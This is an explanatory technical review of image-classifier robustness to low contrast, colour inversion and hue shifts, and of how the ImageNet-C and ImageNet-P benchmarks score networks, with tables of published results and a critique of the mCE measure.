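Dodge and Karam described networks as resilient to low contrast, while other researchers have reported sharp falls in accuracy. A larger test in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2019) shows how both descriptions can be accurate. It covered 13 pretrained networks on the ImageNet validation set at seven contrast levels. The table gives top-1 accuracy for five of them.

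| Network | 100% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 77% | 77% | 74% | 49% | 0% |
| NASNetMobile | 73% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 70% | 69% | 53% | 15% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 69% | 40% | 7% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71% | 68% | 38% | 5% | 0% |

Halving the contrast lowered these networks' accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, but reducing it to 5% lowered every network's accuracy by at least 28 points. A study's conclusion therefore depends on the range of contrasts it tests. Most of Dodge and Karam's evenly spaced settings were in the range where accuracy changes little, while five of the eight levels used by Geirhos and colleagues were at 15% contrast or below.

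The number of classes also affects how severe a failure appears. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 was right 17.5% of the time with 16 categories, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000 classes. Both figures are above chance, although the second looks like complete failure. With 16 categories, a network is also marked correct if it recognises a dog but picks the wrong breed. The two tests used different photographs, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

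Accuracy at low contrast also depends heavily on the choice of network. At 5% contrast, InceptionV3 was right seven times as often as ResNet-50, although their accuracies at full contrast were within 3 points of each other. Both use batch normalisation, so having stored statistics does not alone determine how much accuracy a network loses. Training affects how large the constant terms are relative to the responses to the image.

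To separate the effects of design and training, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner trained InceptionV3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet201, another convolutional network, from scratch under identical conditions. The three designs lost similar proportions of their accuracy at low contrast. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had a larger effect. Networks trained with Adam were less affected by low contrast than the same designs trained with stochastic gradient descent. Training lasted only ten passes through the data and included none of the usual random cropping or mirroring, but the results suggest that the large gap between the pretrained versions of InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 comes mainly from how their developers trained them.

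## Colour inversion: negative images and shifted colours

The argument that an idealised network should tolerate low contrast does not apply to negatives, because inversion reverses the sign of every difference between neighbouring pixels. Hosseini and colleagues tested small networks on negatives in 2017 and found that the networks lost 43% to 88% of their accuracy.

### Digits, small photographs and traffic signs

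The researchers used three collections of images no more than 32 pixels across. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, and GTSRB contains photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. They trained each network from scratch on ordinary images from one collection, then tested it on ordinary images and negatives. None of the networks was trained on ImageNet.

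| Tested on the images | Collection | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| LeNet-5, also trained on shifted and mirrored digits | MNIST | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| VGG variant with 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| VGG variant with 9 layers | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| VGG variant with 8 layers | GTSRB, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| VGG variant with 8 layers | GTSRB, greyscale | 98.12% | 12.29% |
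| Ten people | GTSRB, colour | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Ten people | GTSRB, greyscale | 98.00% | 96.41% |

Guessing gives about 10% on the digits and 3.76% on the signs, so the sign networks did better than chance on the negatives, but their accuracy was still low. They did equally badly in greyscale, where inversion only swaps light and dark, so the failure does not require a change of hue.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better results on CIFAR-10 to its varied training images. The birds in it come in many colours, so a network gains little by associating "bird" with one colour, whereas all examples of a given traffic sign look much alike. This explanation fits the table, but the three collections also differ in number of classes and kind of object, and the experiment did not vary colour diversity on its own. Depth also helped, as the 9-layer network kept 57% of its accuracy on negatives,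 compared with 49% for the 5-layer one.

Adding shifted and mirrored digits to the training set left accuracy on ordinary digits unchanged but cut accuracy on negatives by almost two-thirds. Repeating the experiment several times gave similar results. Accuracy on negatives also declined as training went on, while accuracy on ordinary test images did not.

### How a filter responds to a negative

Suppose a first-layer filter has no bias and has weights wₖ, one for each pixel and colour channel in its patch. Its response to the original patch is z = Σₖ wₖxₖ. Its response to the negative is

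Σₖ wₖ(1 − xₖ) = W − z, where W = Σₖ wₖ

In a pure edge filter, the positive weights on one side cancel the negative weights on the other, so W is zero and the response to the negative is −z. If an edge gives z = 0.6, as in the four-pixel example, this filter outputs 0.6 after the ReLU and a filter with the opposite weights outputs 0. Inverting the edge swaps the two outputs.

Now take a neuron in the next layer that multiplies these two outputs by p and q and adds them. It receives 0.6p from the original and 0.6q from the negative. If p and q are equal, the neuron measures the size of the step whatever its direction, because

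ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|

and inversion makes no difference to it. However, nothing in the design of a standard network makes p and q equal, or even guarantees that a filter with exactly opposite weights exists. Training brings them together only if both directions help to identify the same classes. Every MNIST digit is a light stroke on a dark background, so training on MNIST gives a network no reason to treat dark strokes the same way. For a dalmatian, unequal weights would even be useful, since they would separate dark spots on a light coat from light spots on a dark one.

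Inversion also changes which colour filters respond. A filter that adds the red values and subtracts the blue ones responds strongly to an orange patch with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative of this patch is blue, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so that filter stops responding and a filter for blue responds instead. A reversed edge is still an edge in the same place, but a patch that changes from orange to blue may be evidence for a different object.

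A single filter often responds to both colour and edges. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) point out that a first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue values, so it tends to learn an edge between particular colours rather than edges in general. They measured how well single filters in a pretrained VGG-16 could tell randomly coloured edges from noise. The best first-layer filters were right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the third layer, the best reached 87% to 98%, depending on the angle of the edge. Later layers can therefore combine several colour-specific filters into a more general edge detector, but only 18% of the filters tested reached 75%. Le and Kayal describe the network as trained on ImageNet in their text but on CIFAR-10 in a table caption.

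They then tested the mechanism directly by replacing the first layer with units that ignore the direction of an edge. Each unit computes

o = b + Σ꜀ α꜀ |Σₖ wₖ(xₖ꜀ − x̄꜀)|

where c runs over the colour channels, x̄꜀ is the mean of the patch in that channel, and the α꜀ are positive weights. Inversion changes the sign of xₖ꜀ − x̄꜀, and the absolute value removes the sign. Besides CIFAR-10, Le and Kayal used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels across. The table gives average accuracies over ten training runs.

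| Network | Trained and tested on | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG variant | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 32.7% |
| The same with edge units | CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-18 variant | Tiny ImageNet | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| The same with edge units | Tiny ImageNet | 44.1% | 42.5% |

The edge units removed nearly all of the accuracy loss on negatives, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, inverting an image changed the units' outputs by about one part in ten million, so the rest of the network received practically the same input for both versions. This is good evidence that the failure starts with the signed responses of the first layer. It does not show how much of the failure comes from reversed edges and how much from changed colours, because the units discard absolute colour as well as direction.

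### Shifted colours on ImageNet

Accuracy figures for standard 1,000-class ImageNet classifiers on full negatives are hard to find, and none of the experiments described here includes one. The closest result for negatives is on Tiny ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-18 lost 78% of its accuracy. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) observed that existing robustness benchmarks lacked adequate colour distortions in general.

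There are, however, measurements of a related change. The HSV format describes a colour by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of the three channel values). Rotating the hue by 180° turns each colour into its opposite on the wheel. If M and m are the largest and smallest channel values of a pixel, this rotation replaces each channel value x with

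x′ = M + m − x

while inversion replaces it with 1 − x. A pale yellow of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 becomes a pale blue of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 under the rotation, but a very dark blue of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 under inversion. Grey pixels do not change at all under the rotation. A half-turn of the hue therefore reproduces the colour part of inversion and leaves out most of the exchange of light and dark.

In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023) rotated the hue of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in steps of 10° and ran pretrained networks on the recoloured images. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

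| Network | Original hue | Average over shifts of 10° to 30° | Average over all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 50.1% | 33.1% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 66.2% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 74.7% | 66.1% |

Small hue shifts lowered the accuracy of most of these networks by 2 to 4 points. AlexNet's accuracy fell until the shift reached about 80° in either direction, then levelled off. Changing the saturation reduced accuracy much less. AlexNet's sensitivity to hue shifts may partly reflect its training. The original 2012 procedure varied the colour and intensity of the illumination in the training images, but the widely used PyTorch implementation that Mertens and colleagues tested omits this step.

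These losses are larger than might be expected from the previous section, where people and networks performed almost equally on opponent colours. One difference is that rotating hue in HSV can change perceived brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value in HSV, but yellow looks far lighter, so the rotation can also reverse some edges between light and dark. The 16-category task is also more lenient than one with 1,000 classes.

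In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) laid a uniform, partly transparent colour over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. All the overlays were equally transparent and so reduced contrast by the same factor, which in effect made the grey overlay a control for the loss of contrast. ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the original photographs and 81.9% under mid-grey, but only 51.7% under green and 49.3% under magenta. AlexNet fell from 71.6% to 60.6% under grey and to 11.6% under green.

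A uniform overlay adds the same amount to every pixel in a channel. A filter whose weights sum to zero within each channel cancels this addition, so a network built only on such filters would do equally well under grey and green. The large gap between grey and green shows that these networks also depend on filters that respond to absolute colour. Hu and Shi suggest that green is so harmful because the training set contains too many green pictures, but they did not test this. They also report unusually high accuracies on unaltered photographs (for AlexNet, 15 points above the figure from Mertens and colleagues), so their drops in accuracy are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

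### Learning from the negatives of other classes

A network that can recognise negatives of an object without being trained on them must be able to use what the negatives and ordinary images have in common. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a small VGG-style network could do this. They trained it on ordinary images of all ten classes and negatives of nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. They repeated this with each class's negatives left out in turn and averaged the results.

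| Training images | Batch normalisation | MNIST negatives | CIFAR-10 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | no | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary images only | yes | 28.3% | 38.7% |
| Ordinary images and negatives of nine classes | no | 0% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary images and negatives of nine classes | yes | 97.7% | 75.8% |

The bottom two rows give accuracy on the class that was left out. With batch normalisation, the network applied what it had learned from nine classes to the tenth. Without it, accuracy on the digits was 0%, well below chance. This is probably because every negative image in the training set had one of the other nine labels, so a network could fit the training data perfectly by learning that a dark digit on a light background never belongs to the tenth class.

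The researchers attribute the benefit to batch normalisation stabilising each layer's inputs when the images vary, but they did not isolate this cause. Batch normalisation was also not enough by itself. A network without convolutional layers scored 0% on the excluded digit with or without it.

The CIFAR-10 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test used negatives of training images. The network classified all of the original images correctly, so the 75.8% should be compared with 100%. Inversion changed the predicted label for about a quarter of the images.

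Accuracy on inverted digits also rose, from 29.1% to 99.8%, when the researchers added ordinary and inverted letters from a different dataset, notMNIST, to the ordinary training digits. Adding random noise and its negatives gave no such benefit. With only 10 to 100 inverted letters, accuracy on inverted digits dropped to 0%, perhaps because the network learned to treat a light background as a sign of a letter.

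In a further experiment, Hosseini and colleagues gave negatives deliberately wrong labels, so that a negative of a car counted as "bird". The network learned this rule too, scoring 75.4% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 75.7% on negatives when the new labels counted as correct. The same design trained with correct labels on both kinds of image scored 78.3% and 78.5%. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can therefore label negatives correctly or wrongly, depending on the training data.

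This counts against the claim that convolutional networks cannot use shape. It also weakens the inference that a network that fails on negatives has not learned shape, since it may represent an outline accurately but only as dark on light. However, success on negatives does not prove that a network uses the outline of the whole object. Inversion also preserves the positions of all the small edges that make up a texture, so a network that relies on fur or feathers could also classify negatives correctly. Separating the two requires images in which the outline and texture belong to different classes.

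### How well people recognise negatives

The ten people in the traffic-sign test could consult a reference picture of each type of sign, but nobody had told them that some of the images would be negatives. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that their accuracy fell so little because people notice that the colours are uninformative and use other distinguishing features instead. For example, only one of the signs is an octagon, so people can identify it by its outline alone.

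Faces are a well-known exception because they are hard to recognise in negative. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) note in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that people find negatives harder to recognise than images with shifted colours, and cite R. J. Phillips's 1972 psychology paper *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?* A plausible explanation is that faces, unlike signs, all have roughly the same outline and parts, so telling them apart depends more on shading and on the lightness of skin, hair and eyes, which inversion reverses.

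People should find it easy to name a bicycle in a negative image, but two dog breeds with similar bodies may be as hard to tell apart in negative as two faces. This fits the warning by Hosseini and colleagues about closely related classes. ImageNet contains both kinds of problem, so an error rate on its negatives would be hard to interpret without a matching test on people.

### Semantic adversarial examples

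Hosseini and colleagues also described negatives as a security problem. They introduced the term "semantic adversarial example" for an altered image, even one altered heavily and obviously, that a person would still label correctly but a classifier gets wrong. Unlike the gradient sign attack, inversion requires no knowledge of the target network, yet it would make the traffic-sign network in the 2017 study wrong 87% of the time.

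Inversion has no settings, however, so if it fails on a particular image the attacker cannot adjust it. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore searched over shifts of hue and saturation. With all three HSV components on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered image is

H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1,  S′ = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1),  V′ = V

The same two numbers δ_H and δ_S apply to every pixel. The "mod" operation wraps the hue around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation within its range. The first attempt shifts only the hue, by a random amount. Each later attempt draws a new random hue shift and a saturation shift from a range that starts small and widens slowly. The search stops when the label changes or after 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs the network's output after each attempt, but not its weights.

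On CIFAR-10, the search reduced the accuracy of a pretrained VGG-16 from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of a network trained to resist small adversarial perturbations from 87.3% to 8.4%. The first attempt changed the label of just over 14% of images, so most of the drop came from repeated attempts. The 5.7% is a worst-case figure, and accuracy under a single random shift would be far higher.

Le and Kayal objected to the figure because a large saturation shift can push many pixels to the limit of the scale, which erases the differences between them and can remove part of the object's structure. The networks may therefore have been reacting to lost structure as well as to colour. In their own tests, Le and Kayal kept the saturation changes small and did not search for the worst shift, but accuracy still fell from 82.8% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.4% to 31.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

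Later attacks changed colours more selectively. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes two, ColorFool and ReColorAdv. ColorFool divides the picture into regions and recolours each according to how sensitive it is to colour. ReColorAdv learns one colour mapping and applies it to every pixel.

The hue and saturation search was much less effective on full-size ImageNet photographs. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran it against a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, using 2,966 correctly classified validation images that each showed a single object. The search changed the label of 14.2% of them. The difference from the CIFAR-10 result could come from the data, the network or the selection of clear photographs. Natural Color Fool, a newer attack that recolours each region from a realistic range of colours, succeeded on 92.2%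 of the images.

Fazlija and colleagues also asked people to rate whether the images looked altered, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The 74 people who saw the hue and saturation shifts gave the altered images an average of −1.06 and the real ones 0.92. A separate group gave images recoloured by Natural Color Fool an average of −1.69. People could easily see that the colours had been altered, so these attacks would be a poor choice where a person checks the images before the classifier does.

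## ImageNet-C: a standard set of corrupted images

The studies described so far each used their own photographs, strengths of alteration and scoring methods, so their results are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C so that every network could be tested on the same altered images. They also hoped that a fixed set would stop researchers from reporting only the corruptions their method handled well. In their tests, networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50 made progressively fewer errors on corrupted images, but mostly because they became more accurate on images in general.

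### Fifteen corruptions in four groups

| Group | Corruptions that count towards the score | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

Each corruption has five severities, numbered 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each of the 15 scored corruptions at all five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which makes 3.75 million altered images. They also varied corruptions between images where these vary in real life. For example, every foggy image has its own fog cloud.

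The four extra corruptions do not count towards the score, so researchers can use them to adjust a method without tuning it to the test.

Neither list includes colour inversion. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the code, offers the same 19 functions. The closest is saturation, which makes colours paler at severities 1 and 2 and more vivid at severities 3 to 5, but it leaves the hue unchanged and does not swap light and dark. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence that a network can recognise colour-inverted images.

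### The contrast and blur settings

The settings below come from an adapted copy of the published code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library. This copy uses a different program for motion blur.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | contrast factor | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Defocus | radius of the disk, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Frosted glass | furthest a pixel moves per swap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
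| Motion | standard deviation along the line, in pixels | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Zoom | largest enlargement, approximate | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Gaussian (extra) | standard deviation, in pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Frosted glass blur softens the image slightly, swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, and softens it again. Zoom blur averages the image with a series of enlarged copies, as if the camera had moved towards the object during the exposure. Defocus blurs the whole image equally, whereas a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, a 2022 paper, introduced versions of defocus and motion blur that account for distance.

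ImageNet-C's contrast settings start at 0.4, so they omit the mild reductions that barely reduce networks' accuracy. Dodge and Karam's evenly spaced settings included mild reductions, and low contrast did much less harm than blur in their tests. On ImageNet-C, AlexNet's average error is higher under low contrast (85.3%) than under any of the four scored blurs (78.6% to 82.6%). The difference in settings probably explains most of this reversal.

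The code also moves each pixel towards the photograph's own average in that colour channel, instead of towards a fixed grey. A photograph that is mostly pink therefore fades to pink. This matters for the argument that an idealised network should tolerate low contrast, which assumed that the contrast change was centred on the value the network subtracts. Let g be the value that the network subtracts, m the photograph's average and a the contrast factor. The network then receives

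a(x − m) + m − g = a(x − g) + (1 − a)(m − g)

The first term is the original input at reduced contrast, and the second is a uniform offset that grows as contrast falls. At severity 5, the detail shrinks to 5% of its original strength, while the offset reaches 95% of the difference between the photograph's average and the network's average. Only filters whose weights sum to zero within each channel cancel this offset.

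Fog also lowers contrast. For a photograph whose brightest value is 1, the code adds a cloud pattern F of strength c and rescales the result:

x′ = (x + cF)/(1 + c)

The fog corruption multiplies the photograph's own contrast by 1/(1 + c), which falls from 0.40 to 0.25 as c rises from 1.5 to 3. It is in effect a second contrast test that also adds an uneven white haze.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made corrupted versions of smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. YAMLE's code uses much milder contrast factors for images 32 pixels across, from 0.75 to 0.15, so the contrast change at "severity 3" differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An earlier draft of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), reported that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

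### Corruption error and mCE

To score a network f on a corruption c, researchers first measure its top-1 error E at each severity s. They add up the five errors and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet:

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The result is the corruption error (CE), usually given as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruptions. Lower values are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by AlexNet's error because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under increased brightness but 92.3% under impulse noise.

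For ResNet-50, the 15 corruption errors are:

| Group | Corruption errors |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 |

These numbers add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7. They differ because the 15 values are rounded to whole numbers.

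A corruption error is a percentage of AlexNet's error rate, not of the images tested. ResNet-50's value of 71 for contrast means that it made 71% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet's average error rate under low contrast was 85.3%, so ResNet-50's was about 0.71 × 85.3% = 61%. The same calculation gives about 62% for defocus, 74% for frosted glass, 61% for motion blur and 64% for zoom blur. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9%.

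ResNet-50's three lowest corruption errors are for brightness, fog and contrast, which mainly change the level or range of pixel values and leave fine outlines in place. Its highest error is for frosted glass, which scrambles fine detail.

### Relative mCE and the comparison with AlexNet

A network with few errors on clean images can have a low mCE even if corruption damages its accuracy badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second measure, which subtracts each network's clean error at every severity:

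$$\text{Relative }CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. A value of 100 means that corruption raises a classifier's error by as many percentage points as it raises AlexNet's. Under low contrast, AlexNet's error rose by 41.8 points, from 43.5% to 85.3%. ResNet-50's rose by about 37 points, which gives it a relative corruption error of 89.

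| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
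| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the gain came from better overall accuracy and that robustness itself had "barely changed".

AlexNet's published error rates make it possible to check this conclusion. ResNet-50's clean error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's. If each corruption had raised both networks' error rates by the same number of points, ResNet-50's mCE would have been 74.6. Its actual mCE of 76.7 is slightly worse, so by this standard ResNet-50's lower clean error explains its entire improvement over AlexNet.

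But measuring lost accuracy in percentage points penalises more accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. If a corruption erased the photograph completely, every network would have to guess. AlexNet would lose about 56 points and ResNet-50 about 76, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 135, although no network could have done better.

Another measure is the share of clean accuracy that each network keeps on corrupted images. The table compares the two measures, using error rates calculated from the published scores.

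| Corruption | Points lost, AlexNet | Points lost, ResNet-50 | Accuracy kept, AlexNet | Accuracy kept, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 35 | 37 | 37% | 51% |
| Contrast | 42 | 37 | 26% | 52% |
| Defocus | 39 | 38 | 32% | 51% |
| Frosted glass | 39 | 50 | 31% | 35% |
| Motion | 35 | 37 | 38% | 51% |
| Zoom | 36 | 40 | 36% | 48% |

ResNet-50 kept about half of its accuracy on corrupted images, compared with little more than a third for AlexNet. If it had kept only the same share as AlexNet under each corruption, its mCE would have been about 90. By this estimate, better clean accuracy accounts for about 10 points of the fall in mCE and better robustness for the other 13.

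The claim that robustness barely changed is therefore true for the number of points lost but not for the share of accuracy kept. The share seems the fairer measure here because it does not penalise a network for starting with higher accuracy. ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on both measures under low contrast, but under frosted glass it lost more points and kept only a slightly larger share.

The conclusion also applies only to the networks up to ResNet-50. DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to many later layers, and ResNeXt splits the computation in each block into parallel branches. Both designs had relative mCEs below 100, and their larger versions did even better. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy does not determine corruption robustness.

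Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, relative mCE rose to about 123 for the VGG networks and then fell. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 lowered its relative mCE from 122.9 to 111.1 and its corruption error for contrast from 80 to 74. The network with stored normalisation statistics therefore did better in this comparison, even though such statistics can do harm when contrast falls, as explained earlier.

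Training data also affect mCE. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reports an mCE of 65.8 for a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. Its clean error was 22.4%, only 1.5 points lower than the standard version's. The corruption error for contrast fell from 71 to 53, but the four blur values fell by only 5 to 10 points each. A low mCE can therefore hide uneven progress on blur and contrast.

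### ImageNet-P and changes of label between frames

ImageNet-C measures whether a network classifies clearly altered images correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion set, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a network's label stays the same when an image changes very slightly. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a scaling sequence, for example, the picture changes size slightly from one frame to the next. The ten kinds of sequence include motion blur and zoom blur, but not contrast.

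The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. A set of m sequences with n frames each contains m(n − 1) steps from one frame to the next. If the label changes at k of these steps, the flip probability is

$$FP=\frac{k}{m(n-1)}$$

Suppose a network labels five frames in a row "cat", "cat", "lynx", "cat", "cat". The label changes in two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%, although only one frame has a different label. For noise sequences, researchers compare each frame with the clean first frame instead, because the noise in one frame is not built from the noise in the previous frame.

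ResNet-18's flip probability on scaling sequences was 15.6%, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet. At 15.6%, the label changes nearly five times on average over the 30 steps of a 31-frame sequence. Blur sequences caused fewer changes. ResNet-50's flip probability was about 6% for motion blur and 4% for zoom blur, compared with 9.3% and 5.9% for AlexNet. These figures apply to very small steps and cannot be compared directly with error rates under the much stronger blurs of ImageNet-C.

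The flip probability calculation does not use the correct label. A network that gave every photograph the same label would have a perfect flip probability of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each flip probability by AlexNet's, as they had with corruption error, and averaged the results to get the mean flip rate. ResNet-50 scored 58.0, so it was much more stable than AlexNet by this measure, even though its relative mCE was slightly worse.

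They also measured how much the five highest-scoring classes change order. For example, swapping the top two counts as 2, and swapping the fifth and sixth counts as 1 because only one of them was in the top five. ResNet-18 averaged 3.6 per step on scaling sequences.

The two measures can disagree. Batch normalisation made the order of VGG-19's top five classes less stable, raising its score relative to AlexNet from 78.6 to 80.5, but it slightly improved the mean flip rate, from 66.9 to 65.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less stable, which is true only of the top-five order.

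### How the scoring affects the results

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes the same improvement count more for some corruptions than for others. Lowering a network's error by one percentage point reduces its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness, where AlexNet did fairly well, but by only 1.1 points for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do. The weighting hardly affects ResNet-50's score, since its average error over all 15 corruptions is 77% of AlexNet's, very close to its mCE.

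Relative scores are more sensitive to the AlexNet baseline. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and dividing by such a small number magnifies differences between networks. The error of SqueezeNet, a network with few parameters, rose by about 40 points, which gave it a relative corruption error of 229, by far the highest in the published results.

The score also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by roughly how often they occur in the world, but the benchmark does not estimate those frequencies. Frosted glass counts as much as low contrast, although photographers probably encounter it less often. The four blurs make up 27% of the score and contrast only 7%. If ResNet-50 became immune to low contrast, its mCE would fall by only about 3 points. Anyone interested in a particular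 alteration therefore needs the separate corruption errors as well as the average.

Combining the five severities can also hide differences between networks, because images that no network can classify pull the score towards 100. Suppose AlexNet's errors at the five levels are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, and a new network halves the first four but also misclassifies every image at level 5. Its corruption error is 230/360, or 64. Without the last level it would be 50.

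This is a practical concern because some of the strongest corruptions may hide the object. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-C to test methods for removing a corruption's effect from a network's internal representation of an image. They left out severity 5 because it often obscured the object. Their examples show fog, frost and Gaussian noise, so this reason may not apply equally to blur or low contrast. They also did not measure how often people could still recognise the objects.

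The original ImageNet-C paper has no human accuracy figures either, but Hendrycks and Dietterich called the networks "decidedly subhuman". In the 2018 draft, they inferred that robustness near AlexNet's level must be below human level. Dodge and Karam, and separately Geirhos and colleagues, found that people outperformed networks of that period on blurred images. However, their participants chose among at most 16 categories, and the images and settings differed from ImageNet-C's. Those results make the claim plausible for blur, but they do not show how many ImageNet-C images a person could label correctly at each severity.

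### Saved files and reproducibility

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every corruption in the benchmark includes a little compression. This could matter most for low-contrast images, because saving them as JPEGs lowered the networks' accuracy in the 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. The effect in ImageNet-C may be smaller or larger, depending on how strongly the files are compressed.

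The saved files do let everyone test on identical pixels. In the dataset's instructions, available through Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, its creators strongly recommend using these files instead of generating the corruptions again. Small differences in processing are easy to introduce. TensorFlow, a machine-learning platform with its own version of the dataset, later corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the way it encoded the files. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, corrected its preparation of the images in May 2022, according to its notes on Ecosyste.ms.

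The baseline mCE can vary even for the same architecture. The instructions list the standard ResNet-50 at 76.7, but mention that one research group started from a ResNet-50 at 80.6. That group's repair method lowered the mCE to 74.3, which is 6.3 points below its own starting network but only 2.4 below the standard one. A fair test of a repair method therefore compares the repaired network with an unrepaired one trained in the same way.

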